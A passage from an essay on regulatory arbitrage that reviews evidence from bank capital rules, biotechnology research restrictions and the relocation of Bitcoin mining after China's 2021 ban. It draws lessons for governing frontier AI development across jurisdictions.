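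When a bank's requirement rose by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. Banks met the higher ratio by lending less, and Aiyar and colleagues found no sign that they raised more capital. For each percentage point that lending growth fell at the regulated banks, it rose by about 3 points at the foreign branches that served similar industries. But the branches were much smaller, lending an average of £630 million a quarter, compared with £9.5 billion for the regulated banks. After adjusting for size and for the number of institutions, the researchers estimated that the branches' extra lending offset about a third of the regulated banks' cut.

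So about two-thirds of the reduction in lending remained, even in one of the world's main financial centres, where substitute lenders were already operating. The true leakage may be higher, since companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds. But the study measured the volume of lending, not its risk, and loans from foreign branches were still backed by capital, though perhaps less than the British regulator wanted.

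Britain could have required every foreign bank to operate through a subsidiary. In a companion paper in *Economic Policy*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) argue that making banks choose a single legal form would not solve the problem. Some banking groups did shift loans from their own subsidiaries to their own branches, but much of the leakage came from competition between unrelated banks.

### What moves between countries

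*Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) is the widest study of movement between countries. It tracked the claims that banks in 26 mostly rich countries held on 120 other countries from 1996 to 2007, and matched them with surveys of how each country regulated its banks. Its main model had about 14,000 observations and controlled for distance, language, income and fixed differences between countries.

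Money tended to flow from countries with strict capital rules to countries with lax ones. If a country's capital regulation was one standard deviation stricter, its banks' foreign claims grew 1.05 percentage points faster per year. The same increase in strictness in the receiving country slowed that growth by 0.77 points. For comparison, the average growth rate was 2.9 per cent.

However, lax rules attracted little money unless banks could also expect to get it back. In a related analysis, a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' legal rights was associated with inflow growth about 6 points higher, and differences in regulation mattered much more when the receiving country had strong property rights and good credit information.

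These are correlations, and governments may change their rules in response to flows of money. Houston and colleagues tried to rule this out by predicting regulation from traits such as a country's latitude and its years of independence. The results held, but latitude could affect banking in other ways, so I put less weight on the exact sizes of the effects than on their direction.

The same surveys also contain evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Between 1999 and 2006 most countries tightened their restrictions on what banks may do, even though money was moving towards countries with fewer restrictions. This shows that leakage need not lead governments to loosen their rules, although we can't tell from it what they would have done without the competition.

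A later project found smaller effects. *Cross-Border Prudential Policy Spillovers* (Buch and Goldberg, 2016) combined studies by teams at 15 central banks that ran the same basic regressions on confidential bank data from 2000 to 2014. About a third of the tests showed a significant spillover across borders. For changes in foreign countries' general capital requirements, 75 per cent of the tests showed no significant change in international banks' lending at home. Tighter rules abroad were associated with more lending at home in 19 per cent of the tests and less in 6 per cent. About 10 per cent of the tests would be significant by chance alone.

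Buch and Goldberg conclude that the average effect was not large, but that their method probably understates it. It leaves out banks that entered or left a country entirely, and few governments had yet adopted rules specific to their own country. Many countries also raised capital requirements at about the same time under international agreements, so banks had smaller differences between countries to exploit. The small average effect is therefore partly a result of coordination, and it doesn't show that coordination was unnecessary.

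The British estimate is larger, probably because the foreign branches competed for the same customers in the same market. A lender in another country knows less about a local business and finds it harder to monitor. Leakage seems to depend more on whether a good substitute is already available than on how much two countries' rules differ.

Strict rules at home can also reduce banks' activity abroad. Ichiue and Lambert, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, find that tighter regulation explains about half of the fall in foreign lending relative to GDP between 2007 and 2013, and that rules in banks' home countries mattered more than rules in the countries where they lent. Home regulators often apply capital rules to a whole banking group, including its foreign business, so the group gains less by moving business abroad.

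### Whether the danger moves too

If lending falls at home and rises abroad, the world could end up safer, more dangerous or about the same. In *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, Ongena, Popov and Udell (2011) examined the quality of the loans, studying 155 banks in 16 central and eastern European countries, where western banks owned much of the industry. They used surveys of more than 9,600 firms in 1,976 towns and villages.

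The researchers compared places within one country. Some Czech towns, for example, relied mainly on a bank with an Austrian parent and others on one with a Belgian parent. The same Czech rules applied in all these towns, so a difference in lending might reflect differences between Austrian and Belgian rules. They treated a firm's lack of audited accounts as a sign of risk, since a lender knows less about such a firm.

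An unaudited firm was 6.9 per cent less likely to have its application rejected when the parent banks' home countries were at the 75th percentile of strictness on side businesses, such as insurance and real estate, rather than the 25th. Audited firms saw no significant difference. The western banks operated almost entirely through subsidiaries under local rules, so rules at home should have made no difference. Possibly, banks that couldn't take certain risks at home looked for profit in risk elsewhere.

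The evidence on capital rules is weaker. In the 2011 draft, the rules had no significant effect overall. They seemed to matter where supervision at home was poor, but this was significant in only one of three versions of the test. In the published article, Ongena and colleagues say capital requirements matter "to a lesser degree". They also found that banks from countries with *lower* barriers to new competitors had laxer standards abroad, so a stricter rule at home does not always lead banks to take more risk abroad.

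*Supervisory arbitrage and real effects* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025) studies what happens when supervision tightens in only part of a bank's territory. National supervisors often agree to share information or inspect banks together, but these agreements typically cover only about a quarter of an affected banking group's operations. The groups shift activity, and some risk, towards the operations that aren't covered.

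In the countries that received the extra lending, companies got larger loans at lower rates. Relatively safe firms that the bank already knew benefited most, and they went on to invest more and earn higher profits. Beck and colleagues suggest these benefits may explain why some countries keep looser standards and cooperate so little, but they do not conclude that such arbitrage is good overall, since it can still weaken financial stability. Karolyi, writing about research with Alvaro Taboada on banks that buy foreign banks, concludes that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may not be a cause for concern.

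### When governments set standards too low

Regulators can end up with weak rules even if they all care about safety. *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) models countries with linked financial systems, each with its own bank regulator. Safer banks in one country also benefit the others, but a national regulator has no reason to count that benefit. Independent regulators therefore choose standards that are too low for the group as a whole.

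A common regulator can correct this, but if it has to apply one standard everywhere, it can't adapt to local conditions. *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), the earlier version of the paper, finds that the gain from a common regulator grows as the countries' financial systems become more connected, and the loss from a single standard shrinks as the countries become more alike.

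A much simpler formula than theirs shows how this works. Suppose a country's welfare is

*W* = *ak* + *bk′* − *k*²/2

where *k* is its own capital standard, *k′* is its neighbour's, *a* is how much it values strictness at home, and *b* is how much it gains from each point of strictness next door. Acting alone, the country sets *k* = *a* and ignores the effect on its neighbour. A common regulator sets one standard for both, equal to the average of the two countries' *a* plus *b*. The combined gain is *b*² − *d*², where *d* is half the difference between the two values of *a*. A common standard therefore pays if the spillover is larger than *d*.

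In an example with *b* = 2, if both countries would choose 8 per cent alone, the common standard is 10 per cent and each country gains 2 units of welfare. If they would choose 7 and 9 per cent alone, the common standard is still 10 per cent, but the stricter country gains 5.5 and the laxer one loses 2.5, for a combined gain of 3. If they would choose 6 and 10 per cent, the combined gain is zero.

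So an agreement can benefit two countries overall and still leave the laxer one worse off. The stricter country then has to offer it something to join, or make staying out less attractive.

### How two financial centres produced a common minimum

In the 1980s the United States made staying out of common capital rules less attractive. After Latin American governments stopped paying their debts in 1982, Congress told American regulators to strengthen bank capital and to press other countries to do the same. American banks complained that Japanese competitors held much less capital and could lend more cheaply, and raising requirements only in the United States would have widened that gap.

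International talks were moving slowly in the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main industrial countries. In January 1987 the American regulators and the Bank of England announced a joint proposal for their own capital standards. Any large international bank needed to do business in New York or London, and under the proposal foreign banks might have to meet the Anglo-American standard to expand there. Unless the Committee's other members helped write the rules, they could face rules that the two countries had written without them.

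The Basel Committee published a draft in December 1987 and agreed the final standard, now known as Basel I, in July 1988. The standard gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach a capital ratio of 8 per cent. More than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of it, including many that had no seat on the committee.

This is good evidence that large markets can raise standards, though they may have to make concessions to do it. Japanese banks won permission to count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, and when Tokyo share prices collapsed after 1989, much of that capital disappeared. Aiyar and colleagues point out that the committee set the minimums close to the ratios banks already had, and defined capital so that most banks could comply without raising much more. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American politicians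 were mainly trying to shift costs onto Japanese banks. If so, commercial rivalry shaped the standard as much as concern about safety did.

The 1988 minimum did not stop the leakage in Britain, because the British regulator set a higher requirement and other countries didn't. Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, partly fixes this. It lets each country add a temporary capital requirement, normally up to 2.5 per cent, when lending grows too fast. Other regulators must then apply the same increase to their own banks' loans to that country, which is called reciprocity. If Britain adds 2 per cent, a French bank's London branch must also hold the extra capital against its British loans. The requirement depends on where the borrower is, so a borrower can't avoid it by choosing a foreign bank.

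Reciprocity changes how governments compete but does not end the competition. *The cross-border effects of bank capital regulation* (Bahaj and Malherbe, 2024) models countries that compete for a limited supply of bank capital. A higher requirement in one country can draw capital in or push it out, depending on how much lending falls. For example, if a requirement rises from 8 to 10 per cent, the country's loans need more capital unless lending falls by at least a fifth. In a draft of the paper, Bahaj and Malherbe (2023) conclude that countries acting separately are likely to raise the temporary requirement too much in good times, making it too strict, and cut it too much in bad times, making it too lax.

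### Waiting for the United States

The last part of Basel III is a more recent example of governments reacting to each other. The Basel Committee agreed on it in December 2017, largely because banks' own risk models produced very different results for similar assets. Its best-known element is a floor that stops a bank using its own models from reporting risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the standard method's figure. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, and its minimum capital at 8 per cent rises from €4 billion to €5.8 billion.

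The three jurisdictions with the most at stake took different routes:

- **The EU** began applying most of the package in January 2025. Its floor started at 50 per cent and rises to 72.5 per cent by 2030, according to Humblot, an economist at BNP Paribas. The European Commission twice postponed the rules on trading risk, most recently to January 2027.
- **Britain** postponed its start several times. In January 2025 its regulator moved the date to January 2027 and said it wanted more clarity about American plans.
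- **The United States** published a proposal in July 2023 that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent. Banks campaigned against it, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a version with an increase of about 9 per cent for the largest. The country still had no final rule when Britain and the EU postponed theirs.

Britain and the EU delayed partly because the United States had. EU law lets the Commission postpone the trading rules if other major jurisdictions fall behind. The American delay had mostly domestic causes, including the banks' campaign and then a change of administration.

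In both cases, regulators acted because they expected their banks to lose business to American ones, without waiting for banks to leave. But the EU still went ahead with most of the package, and none of the three abandoned the stricter capital standards they had adopted after the crisis. The common minimum seems to have slowed the competition between them without preventing it.

In 1987, domestic politics in the United States favoured stricter rules, and the country helped raise standards abroad. In this later episode its politics had changed, and it held other countries back. A common standard that depends on one large market can therefore weaken after an election there.

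### Romano's case for different rules

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks Basel went wrong by making countries' bank rules too similar. In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), she argues that regulators know too little about future risks to be confident in any one rule, especially since banks change their business in response. A common rule encourages banks everywhere to follow similar strategies. If the rule is mistaken, they get into trouble together, and there are no banks under other rules to keep lending or to show what would have worked better.

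The risk weights in force before 2008 are an example. Under Basel I, an ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 per cent, a home mortgage 50 per cent, and a loan to a rich country's government zero. From 2002, American rules gave top-rated mortgage-backed securities a weight of 20 per cent.

A bank with $100 million of mortgages needed $4 million of capital. If it sold them and bought $100 million of top-rated securities backed by similar mortgages, it needed only $1.6 million. The rules encouraged banks to hold an asset whose safety depended on rating agencies' models and on house prices not falling across the whole country. When house prices fell, banks in America and Europe lost money on the same kind of security. European banks also held large amounts of Greek government debt, which had a zero risk weight and so required no capital. Private creditors lost more than half of that debt's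 face value in 2012.

Romano would let a country depart from the Basel rules only after a review by other regulators, who would keep monitoring the results and could withdraw permission if the departure threatened the wider system.

Countries are free to set stricter requirements than the Basel minimum, as Britain did, but a higher ratio doesn't correct a mistaken risk weight and could make the shared mistake worse. If the requirement doubled to 16 per cent, the bank would need $8 million of capital for the mortgages and $3.2 million for the securities. It would still save 60 per cent by switching, and the saving would grow from $2.4 million to $4.8 million.

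National rules differed before 2008, but banks still failed in similar ways. The United States had a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights, while most European countries had none. Large banks in both places needed rescuing. Investors' demand for high returns and the industry's trust in credit ratings pushed banks in the same direction, so different regulations might not have produced very different banks.

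Regulators can also combine different kinds of requirement in a common set of rules. Basel III added an international leverage ratio to the risk-weighted capital ratio. The leverage ratio limits the damage when the risk weights are wrong. On its own it would be a poor rule, because a bank would have to hold the same capital against a government bond as against a risky loan, and so would have a reason to choose the loan. The risk weights discourage that choice. A bank has to satisfy both requirements, as an AI developer does under overlapping rules.

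I find Romano persuasive about the danger of a single measure but less so about different countries using different ones. If banks can choose among national rules, some will choose whichever rule is mistaken in their favour. Her proposal deals with this by having other regulators review each departure, which requires a lot of coordination.

### How far banking resembles frontier AI

Loans are much easier to move than data centres, so AI developers would probably relocate more slowly than bank lending did. But the leakage in Britain came partly from the growth of lenders that were already there. AI developers already operate under several governments, and a developer with spare compute could take a restrained rival's customers without building anything new.

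A leakage rate of a third could also matter more in AI than in banking. If regulators want to reduce total risky lending, a rule that keeps two-thirds of its effect is still useful. But if one reckless developer in an AI race could cause a catastrophe, the third that leaks might account for most of the danger.

Capital rules also have the advantage of a number that accountants can check. Even so, regulators spent decades arguing over what counts as capital and how to weight risk. AI model safety has no accepted equivalent of the 8 per cent ratio. Governments could agree on a set of tests instead, but developers would then have a reason to improve whatever the tests measure, much as banks bought assets with low risk weights. If every country used the same tests, a dangerous ability that the tests missed could go undetected everywhere.

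Bank losses are also repairable. In 2008 governments put new capital into failing banks, guaranteed deposits and lent freely. The recession was still severe, but the banking system survived, and regulators could study the failures and write Basel III. Each version of the Basel rules corrected mistakes found in the one before. An AI catastrophe might leave no chance to make such corrections, so a mistaken rule, whether international or national, could do far more harm than it did in banking.

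## Biotechnology and laboratory rules

Some biological research resembles frontier AI more than bank lending does, because a single project could harm people worldwide. Governments have each set their own rules for it since the 1970s. Many of these rules restrict only public funding, so a scientist who finds other money can legally continue the research without moving.

### Recombinant DNA and the city of Cambridge

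In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some worried because nobody knew whether bacteria altered with this recombinant DNA could spread disease outside the laboratory. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. No law backed the request, but there is no record that anyone ignored it. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

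The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned those precautions into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money, but private companies could ignore them.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, went further. Its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, opposed the research, and the city council stopped the riskier experiments for several months while a board of residents reviewed them. None of the members had experience in biological research, according to Cambridge Day, and they heard both sides as a jury would. They recommended letting the research continue under rules adapted from the NIH's. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) then made such rules binding on everyone in the city, including companies. The city's rules were somewhat stricter than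 the federal ones, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*.

A little work did leave Cambridge. According to Gizmodo, Tom Maniatis, then a young Harvard professor, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor, New York, because of the controversy, but returned to Harvard within a few years. In 1978 another Harvard team took an experiment with the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British government laboratory. American guidelines required the highest level of containment for the experiment, and Cambridge had banned work at that level. The team went abroad for a more secure building rather than laxer rules. Its competitor Genentech, a new company, stayed in California and used synthetic DNA, which the strictest guidelines did not cover.

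The Swiss firm Biogen opened a laboratory in Cambridge in 1982, and Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's biosafety ordinance, the most restrictive in the United States, unexpectedly made the city friendlier to business. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, also finds that the local rules enabled the industry to operate. A company that met the rules knew it could stay open, whereas in a town without rules it might build a laboratory and then face angry neighbours. *From Controversy to Cure* credits this clarity with bringing Biogen to the city.

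Cambridge's rules were probably not the main reason biotechnology companies came. Two of Biogen's founders taught at MIT and Harvard, and developers had old factories nearby to convert. A comparable industry also grew up around San Francisco. It is safer to conclude that the rules didn't drive companies away. The Harvard Crimson reported in *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* that in 1981 the council made firms doing DNA work share the cost of enforcement. Biogen still came the next year. Complying cost only slightly more in Cambridge than under the federal guidelines, and leaving would have taken a company away from the universities, so few firms could have gained by moving.

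Other governments did not undercut Cambridge with looser rules. Neighbouring towns passed their own versions of the city's rules, while bills for a national law failed in Congress. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the experiments were less dangerous than Berg's group had feared. Cambridge is therefore good evidence about how firms respond to a moderately strict local rule, but not about whether such a rule would contain a serious danger.

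### Limits on stem cell funding

Embryonic stem cells are valuable for medicine because they can develop into any type of cell in the body, but creating a new line of them usually means destroying a human embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money if they kept that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for.

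Owen-Smith and McCormick (*An international gap in human ES cell research*, 2006) found 132 papers from 1998 to 2004 that used human embryonic stem cells. After 2002, American teams published significantly less than foreign ones. But their papers appeared in more influential journals on average, in an analysis of 32 papers by American teams, 53 by foreign teams and 23 by international collaborations from 2002 to 2004. American institutions also kept entering the field at about the same rate as foreign ones, and made up 21 of the 50 newcomers in 2004.

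American science was losing ground to the rest of the world in many fields at the time, so a gap alone doesn't show that the policy caused it. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) therefore tracked the papers that cited 16 early studies of embryonic stem cells and compared them with the papers that cited 51 early studies of RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, but no policy restricted RNA interference research.

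In 2001, the number of American papers based on the early stem cell work was 51 per cent below the level expected from the comparison with foreign laboratories. The shortfall was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found that the policy had no significant overall effect. Over the whole period to 2010, Americans had a 34 per cent share of embryonic stem cell papers, the same as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem cell research. The two findings are compatible if an early dip in the American share faded as the field grew, since most of the papers came out in the later years.

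Dividing the field by type of research shows a clearer pattern. In *Differential Impact of Science Policy*, Moon and Cho (2014) separated the creation of new cell lines (derivation) from work that could use existing ones.

| American share of papers | 1998–2001 | 2002–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving new stem cell lines | 25% | 13.9% |
| Turning stem cells into other cell types | 25% | 31.6% |
| Medical applications | 25% | 32.7% |
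| All human embryonic stem cell research | 22.2% | 29.7% |
| RNA interference, for comparison | 47.4% | 39.4% |

The American share fell only in derivation. Federal money had not paid for that work before 2001 either, but the new policy also ruled out grants for studying any lines created later, which probably gave American scientists less reason to create them. China and Britain each gained 16.7 percentage points in derivation, and South Korea gained 8.3. These changes are large, but the field was tiny, and the percentages fit American counts as small as two out of eight before the policy and five out of 36 after it. If so, American derivation work grew, but foreign work grew much faster. Little of the work can have physically moved abroad, though a few scientists did emigrate, most famously Roger Pedersen, who left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, in 2001.

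States and foreign governments filled much of the gap. California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, although lawsuits delayed the money. State funding nationwide reached $250 million in 2007, and California accounted for 30 per cent of American publications, according to Vakili and colleagues. They also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil, where scientists and officials saw American reluctance as an opening for their own countries. Here one government's restriction encouraged others to do more of the restricted work, as supporters of the arbitrage argument would expect.

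The recovery began before most of the state money arrived. Furman and colleagues trace it to researchers at the top 25 American universities and to those who worked with foreign scientists. Researchers at the top 25 recovered almost completely, while those at other institutions did not. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers written jointly with foreign scientists also held up after 2001. So the institutions that best avoided the restriction were the richest and best connected. This is an uncomfortable finding for AI, because the developers closest to the frontier have the most money and the most foreign offices.

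Legal limits on the research may have worked better than limits on funding. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, as constrained by explicit rules or prevailing attitudes. From 1999 to 2010, these countries produced 11 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 per cent of other stem cell papers. Countries with flexible policies produced 54 per cent of the human embryonic stem cell papers and 43 per cent of the others. Attitudes to embryos may explain some of the difference, but researchers can't get around a ban by finding a donor.

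President Obama lifted Bush's funding limits in 2009. The limits had kept federal money out of work that destroyed embryos, but they probably did much less to reduce the number of such experiments worldwide.

### Editing embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The twins can pass such changes on to their own children. Chinese guidelines had forbidden the procedure since 2003 but set no criminal penalty. A court convicted He of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

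He Jiankui had trained in the United States but had worked in Shenzhen for years, so his gene-editing experiment was not American work that had moved to China to escape regulation. Weak enforcement there did make the experiment easier, and an American professor took part. Afterwards the Chinese government tightened its rules, even though laxer ones might have attracted clinics and investors. It seems to have cared more about the damage to the country's scientific reputation.

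A better-documented example of a rule that failed at a border comes from fertility medicine. In 2015 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, used a technique that replaces a small part of an egg's DNA with a donor's, to help a couple avoid passing on a fatal disease. American regulators would not have permitted a pregnancy, so his team created the embryo in New York and did only the last step, transferring it to the mother, in Mexico.

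Gene-editing law has the same gap. In KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, the Stanford law professor Hank Greely explains that no federal statute prohibits editing human embryos in a laboratory, and that the Food and Drug Administration gains authority only when someone puts the embryo into a patient. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the agency from considering applications for that step. A company can therefore do much of its research in California and look abroad for a place to implant the embryos.

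The start-up Preventive had been searching for places that allow embryo editing, and its executives had privately spoken of an interested couple, according to a November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Genetically engineered babies are banned*. One of the reporters told KQED that the United Arab Emirates was a possible location. Preventive says its only aim is to prevent hereditary disease. Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, is instead trying to change opinion. It is testing its technology on cells and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*.

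So far these are only plans, and an edited baby is not a catastrophe in the sense of mass harm. But He's experiments, which produced three children (the third born in 2019), show that very little activity can defeat a rule meant to prevent something from ever happening.

Different national rules can also produce useful knowledge. Britain legalised the DNA replacement technique in 2015 under a regulator that approves each case, and doctors in Newcastle reported eight births in 2025. Other countries can learn more from the British records than from one secretive procedure in Mexico.

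### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The controversial kind makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, usually to learn how an outbreak might develop or to prepare vaccines. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for such work on influenza and the SARS and MERS viruses. It also asked scientists with other funding to pause voluntarily. The funding pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them resume. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

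Critics often say that the pause pushed the research abroad. Their main example is an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology to study bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH officials questioned whether some planned experiments fell under the pause, then let the funded work in China continue during the pause, with conditions. The NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that an altered virus grew more than expected. EcoHealth disputed this.

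But the grant began several months before the pause, so the pause can't have caused it. The pause also applied to American-funded work in other countries, and the Wuhan institute had its own scientists, Chinese funding and reasons to study these viruses. Even if the Covid-19 virus came from a laboratory, which nobody has established, that would not show that an American funding decision had sent the work there.

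Nobody seems to have made a comparison for these projects like the one Furman and colleagues made for stem cells, and with only 21 projects it might be impossible. So the evidence for displacement is weak, but it would be weak even if two or three important projects had moved. An average over hundreds of papers was good enough for stem cells, but it would not show a change that small.

Since 2025 the American government has tried to stop funding risky biological research anywhere. A May 2025 White House executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, accused the previous administration of approving research funding in China. According to the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the order ended federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and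 in countries with insufficient oversight.

The detailed rules came fourteen months later in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They prohibit federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad, and for any life sciences research in a country of concern. An independent body must review borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose applicants declare no such risk. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

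A funding condition works somewhat like a market-access rule, because a foreign laboratory that wants American money has to meet American standards. The condition has no effect on a laboratory that can do without the money. Ending a grant in China ends the reports and conditions that came with it, so the American government may learn less about any work that continues.

The other gap is privately funded research. The policy acknowledges that stopping all American work of this kind would take a new law. In the meantime, universities that receive federal funds must report such research every year, even when someone else pays for it. The policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funds to follow similar procedures but does not require them to.

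Scientists disagree about how strict the policy should be. The American Society for Microbiology argues that it will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter oversight, but told a Chinese science magazine that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The magazine's report, republished as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), adds that agencies had suspended 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

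### When a few projects carry most of the risk

Suppose a country has 100 research projects. Each year, 98 of them each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic, and the other two each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The total risk is about 0.3 per cent a year, and the two dangerous projects account for two-thirds of it. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that a few projects carry most of the risk, since most biological research could not start a pandemic.

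Now suppose a strict rule ends the 98 ordinary projects and the two dangerous ones move abroad. The rule looks successful if leakage is measured by the number of projects, since only 2 per cent have moved, but those two carried 67 per cent of the risk. If the new laboratories are half as safe, the yearly risk rises to 0.4 per cent, which is higher than before the rule. If the government had instead stopped only the two dangerous projects, it would have removed two-thirds of the risk with little harm to science.

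Average leakage, as measured for bank lending or stem cell papers, is therefore a poor guide to the danger from pathogens. The microbiologist Richard Ebright says in WBHM's *Trump restricts funding for ‘gain-of-function’ research* that an accidental or deliberate release can cause a pandemic. This may already have happened in 1977, when an influenza strain nearly identical to strains from the 1950s spread around the world. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

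The dangerous projects may not be the most likely to move. They may need rare facilities, as the Harvard team did in 1978, and their leaders may have good careers to lose. But a rule aimed specifically at the worst projects gives the teams running them a reason to leave, and in the stem cell case, growth abroad was concentrated in the restricted work. Whether projects move depends largely on how many places could host them. A government that wants to restrict dangerous work should therefore ask where each of the few worst projects could continue, and it can sometimes name the places.

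Frontier AI development is probably even more concentrated. Thousands of companies build AI products, but only a handful train the most capable models. If an AI law caused a thousand small firms to leave, it would hurt the economy but might hardly change the risk of catastrophe. The departure of one frontier developer could change that risk more. Statistics on start-ups or investment leaving a strict jurisdiction are therefore poor evidence that its rules make AI either safer or more dangerous.

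### Whether professional norms can cross borders

Scientists answer to governments, but they also need colleagues to respect them, journals to publish them and funders to pay for their next project. All three groups can exert pressure across borders. Supporters of decentralised oversight can point to the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, which scientists in many countries respected without a treaty. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers also agreed to stop experiments on making bird flu more transmissible, and they kept to the agreement for about a year.

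A more recent example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Animals and plants might have no defence against them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards such organisms, warned in the journal *Science* against creating them. The American policy of July 2026 ruled out federal funding for creating them. Some scientists think a ban is premature, but the warning at least came years before anyone could create mirror life.

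He Jiankui's experiment shows where this kind of restraint fails. Most scientists in the field opposed implanting edited embryos. Several American researchers knew something of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none stopped him. Journals declined to publish his results and colleagues condemned him only after the twins had been born. A journal may deter the next scientist by refusing to publish a dangerous experiment, but it usually sees the work only when the experiment is over. The new American policy's suggestion that editors consider stricter review of such manuscripts has the same weakness. Funders and university committees can act earlier because they see proposals.

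Norms have worked best in small fields where scientists knew one another, depended on public grants and could postpone an experiment without losing much. Berg's group had a further advantage because its members would have to follow the pause they requested too.

Frontier AI has a weaker version of each of these. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including prominent AI scientists, but most of them were not training frontier models, and no leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk signed and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

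AI developers don't need a journal's approval either. They publish their own reports and release models directly to customers, so a conference can't stop a release by rejecting a paper. Their funders are mainly investors and customers, who often want the next model sooner, while a foundation that funds biology has no comparable reason to hurry a dangerous experiment.

AI developers need a small number of highly skilled employees, who can refuse work, resign or warn outsiders. Employees can do this in any country, and before a model is finished. The developers' need for them may be the nearest equivalent to a scientist's reputation as a check on risky work. But companies may replace employees who leave over safety with people who worry less, and secrecy can prevent colleagues elsewhere from learning what they objected to. Review committees like biology's may be a stronger check. Under the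 American policy, a university's committee must have at least five qualified members, none with a conflict of interest, and an outside body reviews borderline cases before the government funds them. An AI company can set up a similar committee for its training runs, but its managers can overrule it unless someone outside can withhold something the company needs.

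## Data centres and Bitcoin mining

The arbitrage argument depends on computing being able to move. In 2021 a large amount of it did, after China banned Bitcoin mining.

Bitcoin miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. The first miner to solve it adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's ledger and earns new bitcoin. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners go where it is cheap. Before the ban, that was mostly western China.

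### Where the miners went

On 21 May 2021 a financial committee of China's central government announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, officially to cut carbon emissions and free up electricity. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) reports that Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan, which did nearly 90 per cent of the country's mining, had all issued orders against it by 18 June. Some local governments gave companies only seven days to shut down, and Dialogue Earth cites an industry expert's estimate that 90 per cent of China's mining centres had gone offline by the end of June.

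Researchers at the University of Cambridge were tracking where mining took place. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that they used miners' internet addresses, provided in aggregate by mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their winnings. The pools covered about a third of Bitcoin's computing power, and the researchers assumed the rest had the same geographic distribution.

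| Share of Bitcoin's computing power | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

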